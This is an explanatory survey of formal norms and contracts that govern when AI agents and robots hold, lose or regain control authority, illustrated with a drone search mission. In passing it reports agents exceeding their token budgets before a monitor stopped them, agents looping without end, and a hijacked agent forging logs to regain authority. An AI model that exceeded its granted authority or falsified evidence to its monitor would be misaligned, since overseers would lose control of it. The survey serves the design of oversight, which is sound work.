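# Formal contracts and norms for control authority in multi-agent autonomous systems

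## What are control authority, norms and contracts?

A multi-agent autonomous system is a group of robots, programs and people that share a task and can each act without waiting for instructions from the others. Control authority is the recognised right to direct a resource or take a class of actions in such a group. It differs from physical ability. For example, five people may hold radios that can steer a drone while only one of them has the right to steer it. Researchers in multi-agent systems express these rights as norms and contracts that a program can check. A norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits an agent to do something under stated conditions. A contract is an explicit set of norms between identified parties, with conditions for its start, fulfilment, breach and end.

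Such a contract might, for example, govern two drones (A and B), a ground robot and a human operator searching an area divided into sectors. Under this contract, drone A may fly in sector 3 until 14:00. It loses that right if it leaves the sector, if its battery falls below 25%, or if it loses contact with the operator for 30 seconds. Each drone must check the other's position report every 10 seconds and report deviations. After a report, the operator may take control of the reported drone.

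Those few sentences would be enough for four people with radios, but a program needs more, mainly because "may" and "must" have several meanings in ordinary speech.

### Can, may, must and the power to change the rules

A rule that forbids drone A from entering sector 4 does not make it physically unable to fly there. Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013) explain in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that norms belong to social reality, which exists only by joint agreement, so they do not physically constrain anyone.

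In *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026) proved that rules about agents' powers and duties do not affect which actions are physically possible. They model the physical process as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens sit in places and an action becomes possible when the right tokens are present. A separate list records each agent's current powers and duties, and rules add or remove entries as actions occur. The proof is short because the rules never change the net, but the model makes it easy to see two kinds of mismatch between the list and what agents can physically do. In their example, an owner leaves goods with a broker, who has the power to sell them. The broker's bankruptcy ends that power, but the broker still has the goods and can still sell them. Marino and colleagues call this an "illegitimate ability". If a creditor then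 seizes the goods, the broker's duty to sell stays on the list even though there is nothing left to sell. Like the bankrupt broker, drone A at 14:01 can still act without the power to do so, because it is still in the air over sector 3.

Permission, duty and power also need to be kept separate. In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished four things that lawyers had been calling "rights", and paired each with the other party's corresponding position.

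| One party has | The other party has | In the search mission |
|---|---|---|
| a claim | a duty | The operator has a claim that drone A report deviations, and A has the duty to report them. |
| a privilege | no claim | Drone A may fly in sector 3, and the operator has no ground for complaint when it does. |
| a power | a liability | After a report on drone B, the operator can end B's right to steer itself, and B is open to that change. |
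| an immunity | a disability | Before any report the operator cannot do this, unless some other norm provides for it. |

Each row describes one relation from the positions of both parties. Claims and privileges determine what someone must or may do now, while powers and immunities concern who can change that. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025) calls the first group static and the second dynamic. Multi-agent researchers usually call Hohfeld's power "institutional power" to distinguish it from physical strength or ability.

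A party can have the power to do something without having permission to do it. Singh's *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems* gives an example from the Ocean Observatories Initiative, whose members share ocean instruments and data. A system administrator there has the power to admit people by creating their accounts, but must not do so until the membership department approves. If the administrator creates an account without approval, the newcomer is still a member, at least until someone revokes the account, but the administrator has broken a prohibition and may face a penalty. A notation that can express only permissions would get one of these facts wrong, implying either that the newcomer is not a member or that the administrator broke no rule. For much the same reason, van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller designed eFLINT, their language for executable norms, with the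 explicit goal of supporting power as well as permission, prohibition and obligation (*Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*, 2025).

An agent also needs some physical act to exercise a power. Creating the account counts as admitting the member. Pressing a button on the operator's console can count as taking over a drone if the parties recognise it as doing so.

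### Norms, commitments and breaches

Singh writes every norm with the same five parts. The subject is the party the norm focuses on, and the object is the other party. The context is the organisation within which the norm holds. The antecedent is the condition that brings the norm into force, and the consequent is the act or result the norm concerns.

A party breaches a contract by failing to do what it requires or by doing what it forbids, and what counts as a breach depends on the type of norm. A commitment is breached when its antecedent holds but its consequent never does. A prohibition is breached when both hold. An authorisation, Singh's word for a permission, is breached when the subject brings about the consequent while the antecedent is false. It is stronger than Hohfeld's privilege because it implicitly forbids acting outside the stated conditions. A power is breached when its holder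 tries to use it under the right conditions and nothing changes.

Commitments have received the most attention. A commitment is a norm by which one party, the debtor, owes another, the creditor, a result if a condition holds. It is usually written C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent). In artificial intelligence, the word earlier referred to an agent's attachment to its own plan or belief. Singh recounts in *Commitments in multiagent systems* how researchers in the 1980s tried to define commitments between agents as combinations of mutual beliefs and intentions. Singh rejects this approach, crediting the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi with the argument that a commitment can exist regardless of what the debtor believes or intends. This is convenient for machines from different makers, since the operator can read a drone's messages but not its intentions. Some theories of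 teamwork still use mental states to define a joint commitment, which is a team's shared commitment to a goal.

Drone A's commitment to report deviations exists from the start of the mission. When a check shows drone B off course, the commitment becomes "detached", and A now owes the report unconditionally. Sending the report discharges the commitment. If A can no longer send the report, the commitment is violated, and if the mission ends without any deviation, it expires. The parties can also change the commitment on purpose, and Singh (2025), in *Norms and Organizations*, sorts these changes by who may make them. The debtor, here A, can cancel the commitment at the risk of a penalty, or delegate it to a new debtor, perhaps while remaining answerable. The creditor can release the debtor or assign the claim to someone else.

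Delegation in that list moves a duty, whereas delegation of control authority gives another agent part of one's own authority, usually within limits. For example, the operator might let the ground robot direct drone B while the two inspect the same building. Revocation withdraws authority before it would have expired. If drone A's right to fly runs until 14:00 and the operator withdraws it at 13:40, that is a revocation, and the operator needs a power to make it. A handover passes control over a resource from one party to another. Revocations and handovers can both leave late effects, which are consequences that take hold after the authority behind them has gone. For example, the ground robot might carry out at 13:41 a command that drone A sent at 13:39.

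Many contracts also provide for their own breach through reparations, which are obligations that take effect when another norm fails. Kharraz, Azzopardi and colleagues (2023), in *Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame*, write O for obligation, F for prohibition and P for permission, and C ▶ C′ for "if C fails, C′ applies". In their example, two factory robots must lift packages together. The lifting clause is O(lift) ▶ O(lift), so a robot that fails to help gets one more chance. In a sample run, one robot tries to lift twice and the other declines both times. The first refusal triggers the reparation, and the second violates the contract. Their permission differs from both Hohfeld's and Singh's in that when a robot with permission to charge heads for its charging port, the other robot has to let it through.

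### Two meanings of "contract"

Lawyers and multi-agent researchers mean roughly the same thing by a contract. *The Representation of Legal Contracts* (Daskalopulu and Sergot) studies natural gas supply agreements that ran to 200 or 300 pages and could last 25 years. It describes such a contract at one level as a collection of obligations, permissions, entitlements and powers, and at other levels as a collection of procedures or of parameters such as prices and dates. *Extracting Norms from Contracts Via ChatGPT* (Haque and Singh, 2024) calls a contract primarily a set of norms.

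Software engineers use "contract" in a different sense. *Conformance Verification of Normative Specifications using C-O Diagrams* (2012) traces this usage to Bertrand Meyer and the programming language Eiffel, where a contract states what must hold before a routine runs and what will hold afterwards. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Damm and colleagues, 2018) gives the general theory. It defines a contract as a pair consisting of an assumption P about a component's surroundings and a guarantee G about the component's behaviour. A component M satisfies the contract if each of its possible behaviours either meets the guarantee or falls outside the assumption, written M ⊆ G ∪ ¬P.

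A component has to meet its guarantee only while its assumptions hold. Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, describe a warehouse robot whose perception software reports where people are, within a stated error, as long as the robot turns slowly enough for its camera image and laser scan to line up. If the steering software turns the robot faster, that guarantee no longer applies, and the robot can come too close to a worker even though every component has met its own specification. Something similar can happen with the refund-issuing AI agent in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026). The agent's contract requires it to stay within the authorised limit, on the assumption that a policy service supplies valid authorisation. If the service supplies a wrong limit, the agent can overpay without breaking its contract.

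Drone A's battery shows how the two meanings differ. An engineering contract might guarantee that the drone stays in sector 3, assuming it has at least 25% charge. At 20% the assumption fails, and the drone can go anywhere without violating the contract. Under the mission contract, drone A loses its right to fly at 20% but must still check drone B. Engineering contracts of this kind suit parts that one designer assembles, while norms are needed for parties that can break a rule and be held accountable for it. Some recent proposals combine the two. For example, *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) treats AI agents' spending limits as prohibitions and their success criteria as obligations.

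### The search mission as a set of norms

The mission's clauses fit Singh's form easily. Below, Aut, Com and Pow stand for authorisation, commitment and power, and the brackets list the subject, object, antecedent and consequent, in that order. H is the human operator and T is the whole team. The context is always the mission.

| Clause | Formal norm |
|---|---|
| 1. Drone A may fly in sector 3 until 14:00. | Aut(A, H, time before 14:00 and not *ended*, A flies in sector 3) |
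| 2. It loses that right if it leaves the sector, its battery falls below 25%, or it loses contact for 30 seconds. | *ended* becomes true, and stays true, when A leaves sector 3, or battery(A) < 25%, or silence between A and H reaches 30 s |
| 3. Each drone must check the other's position report every 10 seconds. | Com(A, T, 10 s since A's last check, A checks B's report), and the same with A and B exchanged |
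| 4. Each drone must report deviations. | Com(A, H, A's check shows B deviating, A reports B to H), and the same with A and B exchanged |
| 5. After a report, the operator may take control. | Pow(H, B, H has received a report on B, H takes control of B), and the same for A |

Clause 1 raises the question of how to state an ending so that everyone identifies the same moment, since the two clocks may disagree and the drone may be halfway along a search line at 14:00. The word "may" in the clause is also ambiguous. Under the reading that Kharraz and colleagues use, the other party would have to keep drone A's way clear, while an authorisation in Singh's sense does not specify whether it must.

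Without the words "and stays true" in clause 2, drone A would regain its right as soon as the radio link returned. The English version leaves this point open. The three triggers also differ in fault. Leaving the sector is itself a breach, a low battery may be nobody's fault, and the fault behind a broken link could lie at either end. Because the drone is in the air when it loses its right to be there, it is immediately in breach under the contract's literal terms. No clause specifies whether it should land, hover or fly home across a sector where it never had authority. Whether it stops at all depends on its software.

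In clause 3, it is hard to decide to whom drone A owes the checking. The norm above names the team. If drone B were the creditor instead, it could release A from watching it, which would be odd. Ten seconds between checks may also be too long, since a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 150 metres in that time. And A checks B's own report, so if B's position sensor is faulty, B can appear to comply when it does not.

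Clause 4 has no deadline, so a drone that sends no report violates it only once reporting becomes impossible. Adding "within 5 seconds" sets a deadline but gives the drone no incentive to comply. A designer could create one by adding a sanction, a penalty imposed after someone detects the breach.

The "may" in clause 5 has to grant a power. If it granted only a permission, drone B would keep its authority to steer itself after the takeover, and two parties would have the right to direct one machine. Powers and permissions are easy to confuse. Haque and Singh say that a right to terminate a contract is usually a power, because using it changes what the parties owe each other. Yet their first example of a correct extraction by ChatGPT labels a termination clause as an authorisation. Even if clause 5 grants a power, it doesn't specify when control should pass. The operator could ignore the report,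 or take over in the middle of a manoeuvre without knowing what the drone was doing. Drone B could also keep following its own autopilot after the operator presses the button, unless the designers use regimentation, which is enforcement that makes the forbidden action impossible.

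## How can a contract say when an agent's authority ends?

Clauses 1 and 2 of the search contract end drone A's right to fly at a set time, or earlier if it leaves its sector, runs low on battery or loses contact. A program can apply clauses like these only if each can be expressed as a condition that is either true or false at any moment. That condition is obvious for some reasons to end authority, such as the time, but has to be devised for others, such as a loss of trust.

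### Seven kinds of trigger

Existing proposals for robots and AI agents end authority for seven main reasons. The table gives a possible test of each for drone A.

| Trigger | Possible test for drone A |
|---|---|
| Expiry | More than 3,600 seconds have passed since 13:00. |
| Exhausted resource | The battery charge is below 25%. |
| Completed task | The operator's computer holds a usable photograph of every part of sector 3. |
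| Breach | The drone's position is outside sector 3. |
| Changed context | The operator has heard nothing from the drone for 30 seconds, or someone has changed its flight software. |
| Loss of trust | The drone has failed three checks within an hour. |
| Human override | The drone has received a valid withdrawal order from the operator. |

The first two tests need only a clock and a battery gauge. Completion is harder to test because the agent that did the work is a poor judge of it. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which deals with AI agents that run in repeated cycles, assumes nothing about the worker. On that assumption, the contract must set a condition on the finished work, and a party that the worker cannot reach must judge whether it is met. The table therefore refers to photographs on the operator's computer, not to a message from the drone that it has finished.

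A contract that ends authority when trust is lost needs a threshold, which the literature mostly omits. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a design for fleets of robots, lets a "trust downgrade" end a robot's authority. It lists repeated failures and policy violations as causes but doesn't specify how many failures it takes. The threshold of three failed checks in the table is invented, and a designer would have to choose such a number.

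A change of context is difficult to test for because almost anything can change. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) propose that a user who grants authority should also list the kinds of change under which the grant should remain valid, a list they call a transition envelope. A monitor outside the agent's control labels each relevant change, and if any label since the start is missing from the list, the monitor suspends the grant before the agent's next protected action. Zhang and Zhang sort the changes into six classes, including new tools, new subagents and a new phase of the task. A new phase is easy to miss because the agent itself can stay the same. For example, an AI agent that moves from testing code on one computer to publishing it can have the same tools as before, but its mistakes now affect other people. Drone A would go through a similar change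 if it switched from photographing the ground to dropping supplies.

In the formal model of *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026), a supervisor can override an agent by withdrawing its autonomy without anyone else's consent, but only if the supervisor's own decision rule accepts the change. The theorem doesn't guarantee that every rule will accept it. For instance, if the operator's console had a rule against withdrawing authority while the drone was over a road, the override would fail there. A designer who relies on an override therefore has to prove that the rule accepts every appropriate withdrawal, or provide a separate way to withdraw authority that bypasses the rule.

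The seven tests also differ in whether they can become false again. Elapsed time only grows, so authority that ends after a set time stays ended. But radio contact can return, and a drone that has left its sector can fly back in. Ye and Tan's contract, the best-specified one for AI agents, mainly uses quantities that only grow.

### Drone A under an Agent Contract

Ye and Tan designed Agent Contracts to keep AI agents from spending indefinitely. Their opening example is a research system from late 2025 in which two of the four agents kept asking each other for clarification. The exchange lasted eleven days and cost $47,000 because the system had no budget or stop condition.

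An Agent Contract is a tuple C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ). The right-hand column shows one way to fill it in for drone A.

| Part | What it specifies | Drone A |
|---|---|---|
| I | acceptable inputs | a map of sector 3 |
| O | the required output and its minimum quality | photographs of a stated resolution |
| S | the skills the agent may use | flying, photographing, sending |
| R | a budget bᵢ for each resource i | 75 percentage points of battery charge |
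| T | the start time t_start and the duration τ | 13:00 and 3,600 seconds |
| Φ | success conditions φᵢ with weights wᵢ, and a threshold θ | whole sector photographed (0.8), photographs received (0.2), θ = 1 |
| Ψ | events that end the contract regardless of success | spent budget, elapsed time, cancellation, unrecoverable error |

The contract starts in the state DRAFTED, becomes ACTIVE, and ends in one of four states. Each transition has a guard, a condition that must hold before the contract can change state. Below, cᵢ is the amount of resource i used so far, and 1[φᵢ] equals 1 if condition φᵢ holds and 0 if it doesn't.

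| From | To | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| DRAFTED | ACTIVE | someone activates the contract and the resources are available |
| ACTIVE | FULFILLED | Σ wᵢ · 1[φᵢ] ≥ θ |
| ACTIVE | VIOLATED | cᵢ ≥ bᵢ for at least one resource |
| ACTIVE | EXPIRED | t − t_start > τ |
| ACTIVE | TERMINATED | someone sends a cancel signal |

Suppose the operator activates the contract at 13:00 with a full battery, and drone A has photographed the whole sector by 13:40. The success score is then 0.8, which is below the threshold θ. At 13:42 the last photographs arrive, the score reaches 1, and the contract is FULFILLED. Drone A therefore loses its authority 18 minutes earlier than it would have under clause 1, which has no condition for finishing the job. If the designer had set θ at 0.8, the contract would have ended at 13:40 with the last photographs still on board.

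Suppose the drone doesn't finish. If it uses 1.5 points of charge per minute, it spends its 75 points by 13:50 and the contract becomes VIOLATED. If it uses 1.2 points per minute, it has spent 72 by 14:00, and the contract becomes EXPIRED at the first check after that.

If the drone uses 1.25 points per minute, the definitions conflict. At exactly 14:00 it has used 75 points and has 25% left, which isn't below 25%. It has also been flying for exactly 3,600 seconds, which isn't more than τ. Ye and Tan count a budget as satisfied when cᵢ ≤ bᵢ, and 75 ≤ 75 is true. But the guard for VIOLATED is cᵢ ≥ bᵢ, and 75 ≥ 75 is also true, so the drone ends up in violation even though it has kept within every limit.

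An agent rarely uses exactly its limit of battery charge, but it often uses exactly its limit of anything counted in whole numbers. An agent that is allowed three attempts and succeeds on the third meets the guards for FULFILLED and VIOLATED at the same moment. The "≥" is useful because the agent mustn't begin a fourth attempt, but using the third doesn't breach the contract. The contract would avoid this problem by stopping the agent when cᵢ ≥ bᵢ and recording a violation only when cᵢ > bᵢ.

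The end state of a contract that runs out of time is also ambiguous. Ye and Tan describe VIOLATED as breaching a constraint in R or T before the agent succeeds, and EXPIRED as exceeding the duration τ. Since τ is part of T, a contract that runs out of time unfinished fits both descriptions. A program that follows the guards will choose EXPIRED, but an auditor who follows the definitions could choose VIOLATED. This matters if violations lead to penalties, because a drone that stops on time with work unfinished is quite different from one that keeps flying past the deadline. Ye and Tan also write that every contract reaches exactly one end state, which requires the program to check the guards in a fixed order.

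Two of drone A's original triggers, radio silence and leaving the sector, don't fit the scheme well. Consumption of a resource in Ye and Tan's sense accumulates, whereas silence goes back to zero with each message, and leaving the sector doesn't overspend a budget. A designer can add both events to Ψ, but neither would lead to an end state, because the guard for VIOLATED tests only budgets and the guard for TERMINATED tests only for a cancel signal. The monitor could send the cancel signal itself, but the log would then show the same end state for a drone that left its sector as for one that the operator called back because of rain.

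Like clause 2, the end states don't specify what a flying drone should do next. The contracts in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) include a controller that only the system can operate, which can carry out a prescribed termination procedure. They also include a test, called "stop", that checks whether the contract has become inactive. Drone A's procedure might be to climb, follow a fixed corridor home and land, with "stop" becoming true once its rotors are still.

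### What the four experiments tested

Ye and Tan tested their contracts on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, two Google language models from 2025. The main resource was tokens, the small pieces of text that such models read and write.

In the first experiment, one agent wrote Python code and another tested it and either approved it or asked for changes. The pair worked on 70 programming problems twice, once with a contract and once without. With the contract, they had 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds, and prompts that showed what they had left. Without it, they had up to six rounds and no token limit. Average token use fell 90% under the contract, from 34,606 to 3,461, and the variance was 525 times lower. The success rate fell from 60.0% (42 problems) to 52.9% (37 problems). This difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13), but an experiment with only 70 problems could easily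 miss a real loss of this size.

The token guard probably contributed little to the reduction in token use, because the average run used only about 7% of its budget. The contract halved the number of calls to the model, from 9.0 to 4.5, and the average call shrank from about 3,850 tokens to about 770. The shorter calls suggest that the budget prompts, or avoiding long late rounds, mattered more than the threat of being cut off. The experiment can't separate these effects, since the prompts, the token limit and the number of rounds changed together.

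The second experiment used a team of three agents that researched, analysed and reported on 50 topics. A coordinating program divided a budget of up to 100,000 tokens among them. The shares never added up to more than the total, as expected, because the program checked the sum before handing them out. Actual token use is harder to control. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it.

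The monitor stopped a runaway agent, which Ye and Tan count as a success for enforcement, but the agent had already exceeded its token budget by 40%. The monitor receives a call's token count only after the call returns, so it can block the next call but not the current one. The excess of 16,000 tokens was also larger than the reserve that Ye and Tan recommend, which is 10 to 15% of the total. A designer can limit such overruns by capping the length of each reply and refusing any call that could use more tokens than remain in the budget. Drone A's battery is easier to manage because its gauge can be read during the flight.

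In the same experiment, report quality varied far less under contract, with a standard deviation of 1.75 against 9.07 without one. Most of the difference came from one disastrous report by the team without a contract. When Ye and Tan left it out, the variance was only 1.4 times lower under contract.

The third experiment varied the time limit and the amount of reasoning on 50 logic puzzles.

| Mode | Time limit | Average reasoning tokens | Correct | Timed out |
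|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 30 s | 0 | 70% | 26% |
| Economical | 60 s | 718 | 76% | 14% |
| Balanced | 90 s | 1,519 | 86% | 10% |

In Ye and Tan's results, the contracts' expiry time may have prevented more correct answers than a lack of reasoning did, although they conclude that users can gain accuracy by allowing more reasoning. If every timeout counted as a failure, the urgent mode had 13 timeouts and 2 wrong answers, the economical mode had 7 timeouts and 5 wrong answers, and the balanced mode had 5 timeouts and 2 wrong answers. Most of the accuracy gap between the urgent and balanced modes would then come from contracts that expired before the agent answered.

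In the fourth experiment, agents wrote crisis messages for 24 urgent scenarios. Agents with a quality threshold and a limit on rounds used 23% fewer tokens (p = 0.005), with no significant difference in quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted anything. Agent Contracts are best suited to preventing this kind of failure, though a simple limit on rounds would have been enough to prevent this one.

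### Agreements with people and other robots

The agents in these experiments couldn't refuse their contracts, but those in the human-agent teams of van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019) can. One party proposes a "work agreement", which has the same four parts as a commitment, and the other accepts or rejects it. Once accepted, it works much like a commitment and is violated if it isn't satisfied by its deadline. The parties can generally cancel it, although higher rules may restrict this.

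Van Diggelen and colleagues give practical reasons for letting a machine object. A commander might order a drone back to the command post without knowing that its battery is too low for the trip, and the drone should report this instead of trying and failing. If the drone has detected hostile fire on the way, it should suggest a safer alternative.

Work agreements also differ from Agent Contracts in that the agent can do more when they end, not less. An Agent Contract grants authority, whereas a work agreement restricts an agent that could otherwise decide for itself. One of van Diggelen and colleagues' examples forbids a drone to fly above a village. If that agreement expired at 14:00, the drone could fly over the village at 14:01. If every norm lapsed whenever the radio failed, drone A would be grounded, but the other drone would be free to fly over the village. It is safer to let permissions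 lapse when something goes wrong and to keep prohibitions in force until someone deliberately lifts them.

The machine's software must also represent the agreement. Van Diggelen and colleagues use "semantic anchors" to translate norms into the program's variables. For example, a ban on left turns sets a variable named "tl_permitted" to false, and something has to set it back when the ban ends. They leave open how to translate norms for neural networks, which have no single variable for turning left. They built a prototype in which a simulated swarm of drones guarded a military compound and could make work agreements with its commander. The prototype shows that the parts can run together, but they didn't measure whether the agreements improved anything.

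Robots also give each other tasks, which can involve several kinds of authority. Qin and colleagues distinguish four, using the example of a delivery robot that asks a second robot to open a secure door. The delivery robot has request authority, which is the right to ask, and the door robot has execution authority, which is the right to comply. Override authority determines whether the request can interrupt the door robot's other work, and audit authority determines whether the robots must record the exchange. In this example, the request can't interrupt other work, and the exchange must be recorded. A fleet manager could take away a robot's override authority and still let it ask for help.

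Authority does not pass automatically down a chain, so every link needs its own approval. If the delivery robot may ask the door robot for something, and the door robot may ask an inspection robot, the delivery robot still has no right to ask the inspection robot. This keeps authority from spreading but makes it harder to revoke. Suppose a supervisor revokes the delivery robot's right to ask because its sensors have failed. The door robot's right to ask the inspection robot can still pass its own test, even though the delivery it served has been cancelled.

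In Qin and colleagues' scheme, authority ends when trust is lost, when a human overrides it, or when its task is over. Since the links in a chain belong to one task, ending the task would end them all. Even then, a revocation takes effect only at the next request, so a door that is already opening keeps opening.

They tested the design in a simulation of four robots, with five scenarios and 300 runs in total. They compared it with a single central controller and with a design that splits each robot into four agents. Their design reduced authority conflicts and policy violations in every scenario, and it resolved more failures at the lowest possible level. However, they built both comparison systems themselves, no messages were lost in the simulation, and none of the scenarios is about withdrawing authority.

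### Can an agent regain authority automatically?

Under clause 2, if drone A's radio link fails for 40 seconds and then returns, the drone does not regain its authority until someone renews it. In hilly country the operator might have to do this every few minutes. Letting the authority return with the signal would avoid these renewals.

Some contracts include provisions for recovery. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines a contract as C = (P, I, G, R), where P is the preconditions, I the invariants that must hold throughout, G the policies on matters such as tool use and spending, and R recovery. Its sequel, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), gives the full definitions and divides the invariants and policies into hard and soft constraints. A single violation of a hard constraint breaches the contract, while a violation of a soft one leads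 to a corrective action selected by R, and the agent has a limited number of steps to return to compliance.

The standard has three parameters, p, δ and k. The agent must meet all its hard constraints at every step with probability at least p. Also with probability at least p, whenever the share of soft constraints it meets drops below 1 − δ, the agent must raise it back to that level within k steps. Suppose drone A has ten soft constraints, including one to stay 20 metres inside the sector boundary, and that δ is 0.1 and k is 3. If it breaks two of them, its share drops to 0.8, and it has three steps to get back to 0.9. If it breaks only the boundary constraint, its share is exactly 0.9 and it doesn't have to recover, so it could fly too close to the boundary for the whole mission and still meet the standard.

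In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) object to automatic recovery that relaxes a limit. In their framework, no automatic intervention may give the agent more freedom than it had before. The controller can keep its thresholds u, tighten them, or stop the agent ({u′ ≤ u_current} ∪ {STOP}). Instead of relaxing a limit, the system notifies a human. Their main reason is security, since an attacker who learned what makes the system relax a limit could create those conditions on purpose.

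This is a good argument against loosening limits, but it mostly doesn't apply to Agent Behavioral Contracts. Bhardwaj and colleagues define recovery as a series of corrective actions, during which the constraints stay the same. A drone that turns back towards the middle of its sector gains no authority by doing so, and it had lost none, because it broke only a soft constraint.

If thresholds only ever tighten, an agent can also lose its authority during normal operation. If each false alarm cuts the permitted radio silence by a third, the limit goes from 30 seconds to 20, then to about 13, then to about 9. A drone that normally reports every 10 seconds would then lose its authority in ordinary flight. Marín and Chaudhary set a floor for each threshold, which would prevent this failure, but once every threshold is at its floor, the only stronger response left is STOP. They prove that the controller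 always has a permitted move, but the proof relies on STOP being one. They leave to future experiments whether an agent could keep working for long under these rules.

Zhang and Zhang allow authority to return, but only up to a fixed ceiling. At the start, the user sets this ceiling, B, which contains every effect the agent could ever be allowed to cause. The user also sets a smaller set of effects that is active at first. The active set can shrink at any time, but it can grow again only if the agent meets stated evidence conditions, and the monitor always removes anything outside B. Only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling.

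The proof that the agent can't exceed B is a chain of inclusions:

Eff(Sₜ, aₜ) ⊆ Req(aₜ) ⊆ Pₜ ⊆ B

The actual effects of action aₜ in state Sₜ lie within the effects the monitor has verified in the request. Those lie within the currently active authority Pₜ, which lies within B. The argument depends most on the first inclusion, which fails if a tool has effects that its description omits. The argument also requires every protected effect to pass through a monitor the agent can't alter.

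For drone A, B might contain flying in sectors 3 and 4, hovering and landing, with everything except flying in sector 4 active at first. When contact is lost, the active set shrinks to hovering and landing. After a minute of steady contact, sector 3 becomes active again. Sector 5 can never become active because it is not in B. Zhang and Zhang warn that if the drone's own log is enough to show steady contact, a hijacked drone can falsify the log, and the only remaining guarantee is that the active set stays within B. Confirmation from the operator's station would give a tighter guarantee.

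Two papers from November 2026 take similar positions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* also has a principal set a ceiling on an agent's authority. That authority can shrink when the evidence for the agent's safety no longer applies and recover when there is sufficient evidence again. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* is stricter, letting a supervisor withdraw autonomy alone but requiring a joint step by the whole team to restore it.

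All of these proposals prevent an agent from raising its own outer limit. They disagree about whether evidence can restore authority below a limit that a person has already accepted, and the answer probably depends on why the authority ended. If someone forges drone A's radio contact, the worst result within that limit is that the drone flies in sector 3, which the operator already allowed at 13:00, so restoring its authority automatically seems reasonable. If the drone lost its authority because it left its sector, coming back doesn't explain why it left, and a person should find out before it continues. This judgement rests only on the arguments, since neither Marín and Chaudhary nor Zhang and Zhang have yet tested their rules in experiments.

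### Cases that no clause foresaw

Suppose a rescue helicopter crosses sector 3 at 13:30, and drone A can avoid it only by flying into sector 4. Under clause 2, drone A then loses its authority. Nobody thought of helicopters when they wrote the contract, and a clause about them would still not cover balloons or falling trees.

Economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore, in work from 1986 onwards, address the gaps by assigning residual control rights, which are rights to decide cases the contract doesn't cover. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) suggests dividing such rights between AI agents and people. Agents would keep urgent local decisions such as evasive manoeuvres, routine decisions with clear measures and limited risk, and decisions that depend on information only they have. People would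 keep long-term strategy, new questions of value, and decisions with serious or irreversible safety risks. An agent that is unsure would pass the decision to a person.

For the search mission, this could become a sixth clause. When the contract doesn't cover a situation, drone A would decide on any manoeuvre needed to avoid a collision within the next 10 seconds, and the operator would decide everything else. The clause would also have to suspend clause 2 during the manoeuvre, or the drone would lose its authority by making it.

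Miehling and colleagues point out that many small, low-risk decisions by an agent can add up to a large one that nobody chose, and that a person who receives a decision needs time to understand it. Their categories can also overlap. If the drone can only avoid the helicopter by diving towards a crowd, the decision is urgent, which assigns it to the drone, and possibly irreversible, which assigns it to the operator. With two seconds left, the operator can't decide in time, so the drone's software will make the choice regardless of who has the authority.

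## What can formal logic prove about control and fault?

Formal logic can prove what follows from a contract's clauses, although no contract can cover every situation. Such proofs can show what each group of agents can do after a handover, who is at fault after a breach, and whether a supervisor can always take authority back. Researchers have developed separate logics for these problems, and each one gives definite answers within its own model.

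### What a group can do before and after a handover

*Reasoning about the Transfer of Control* (van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge, 2010) models handovers in a system described by a set of true-or-false variables. Each variable belongs to exactly one agent, and only that agent can change it. In the paper's logic, DCL-PC, the formula ◇{A,H} φ means that agents A and H can together set their variables so that φ becomes true, while all other variables keep their values. The transfer A ⇝ₘ H means that A gives control of variable m to H. A can do this only if it controls m, and the transfer does not change m's value.

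Suppose drone A has landed on its pad with its motor running. Drone A controls the variable m, "motor on", which is true. The operator, H, controls the variable g, "pad light green", which is false. The ground robot may approach when the light is green, so the motor should be off by then. Drone B controls neither variable. The table shows what each group can bring about before and after drone A gives control of m to the operator.

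| Group | Motor off (¬m), before | Motor off, after | Motor off and light green (¬m ∧ g), before | Motor off and light green, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no | no |
| H | no | yes | no | yes |
| A and B | yes | no | no | no |
| B and H | no | yes | no | yes |
| A and H | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The operator can now make the pad safe alone, which previously took both A and H. Together, A and H can do exactly what they could before, because one of them still controls the variable. The motor keeps running until the operator turns it off.

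Designers can combine single transfers into longer programs using sequence, choice, repetition and tests. For a program τ, ⟨τ⟩φ means that at least one run of τ ends with φ true, and [τ]φ means that every run does. If drone A doesn't control m, the transfer A ⇝ₘ H has no runs, so [A ⇝ₘ H]φ is true for any φ. A designer who proves only the second form may have proved something about a handover that can never happen. Van der Hoek and colleagues therefore state both forms in an example where agents pass a shared resource to whoever has requested it.

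The logic also has a set of axioms that is proved sound and complete, meaning that the axioms prove exactly the formulas that are true in every model. The proof relies on the fact that, with a fixed set of agents and variables, every formula is equivalent to a finite list of cases, each stating who controls which variables and which variables are true. For example, "drone A can give m to the operator, who can then stop the motor" reduces to "drone A controls m".

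A computer can check such formulas in two ways. Model checking tests whether a formula is true in a given situation, and satisfiability checking tests whether it is true in at least one possible situation. Van der Hoek and colleagues state that both problems are PSPACE-complete. This means a program can solve them with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, although its running time may grow exponentially. *DL-PA and DCL-PC* (2014) reports a flaw in their proof for model checking, but confirms the result and gives a correct proof for both problems. Handovers do not raise the complexity class, because CL-PC, the older logic without them, was already PSPACE-complete.

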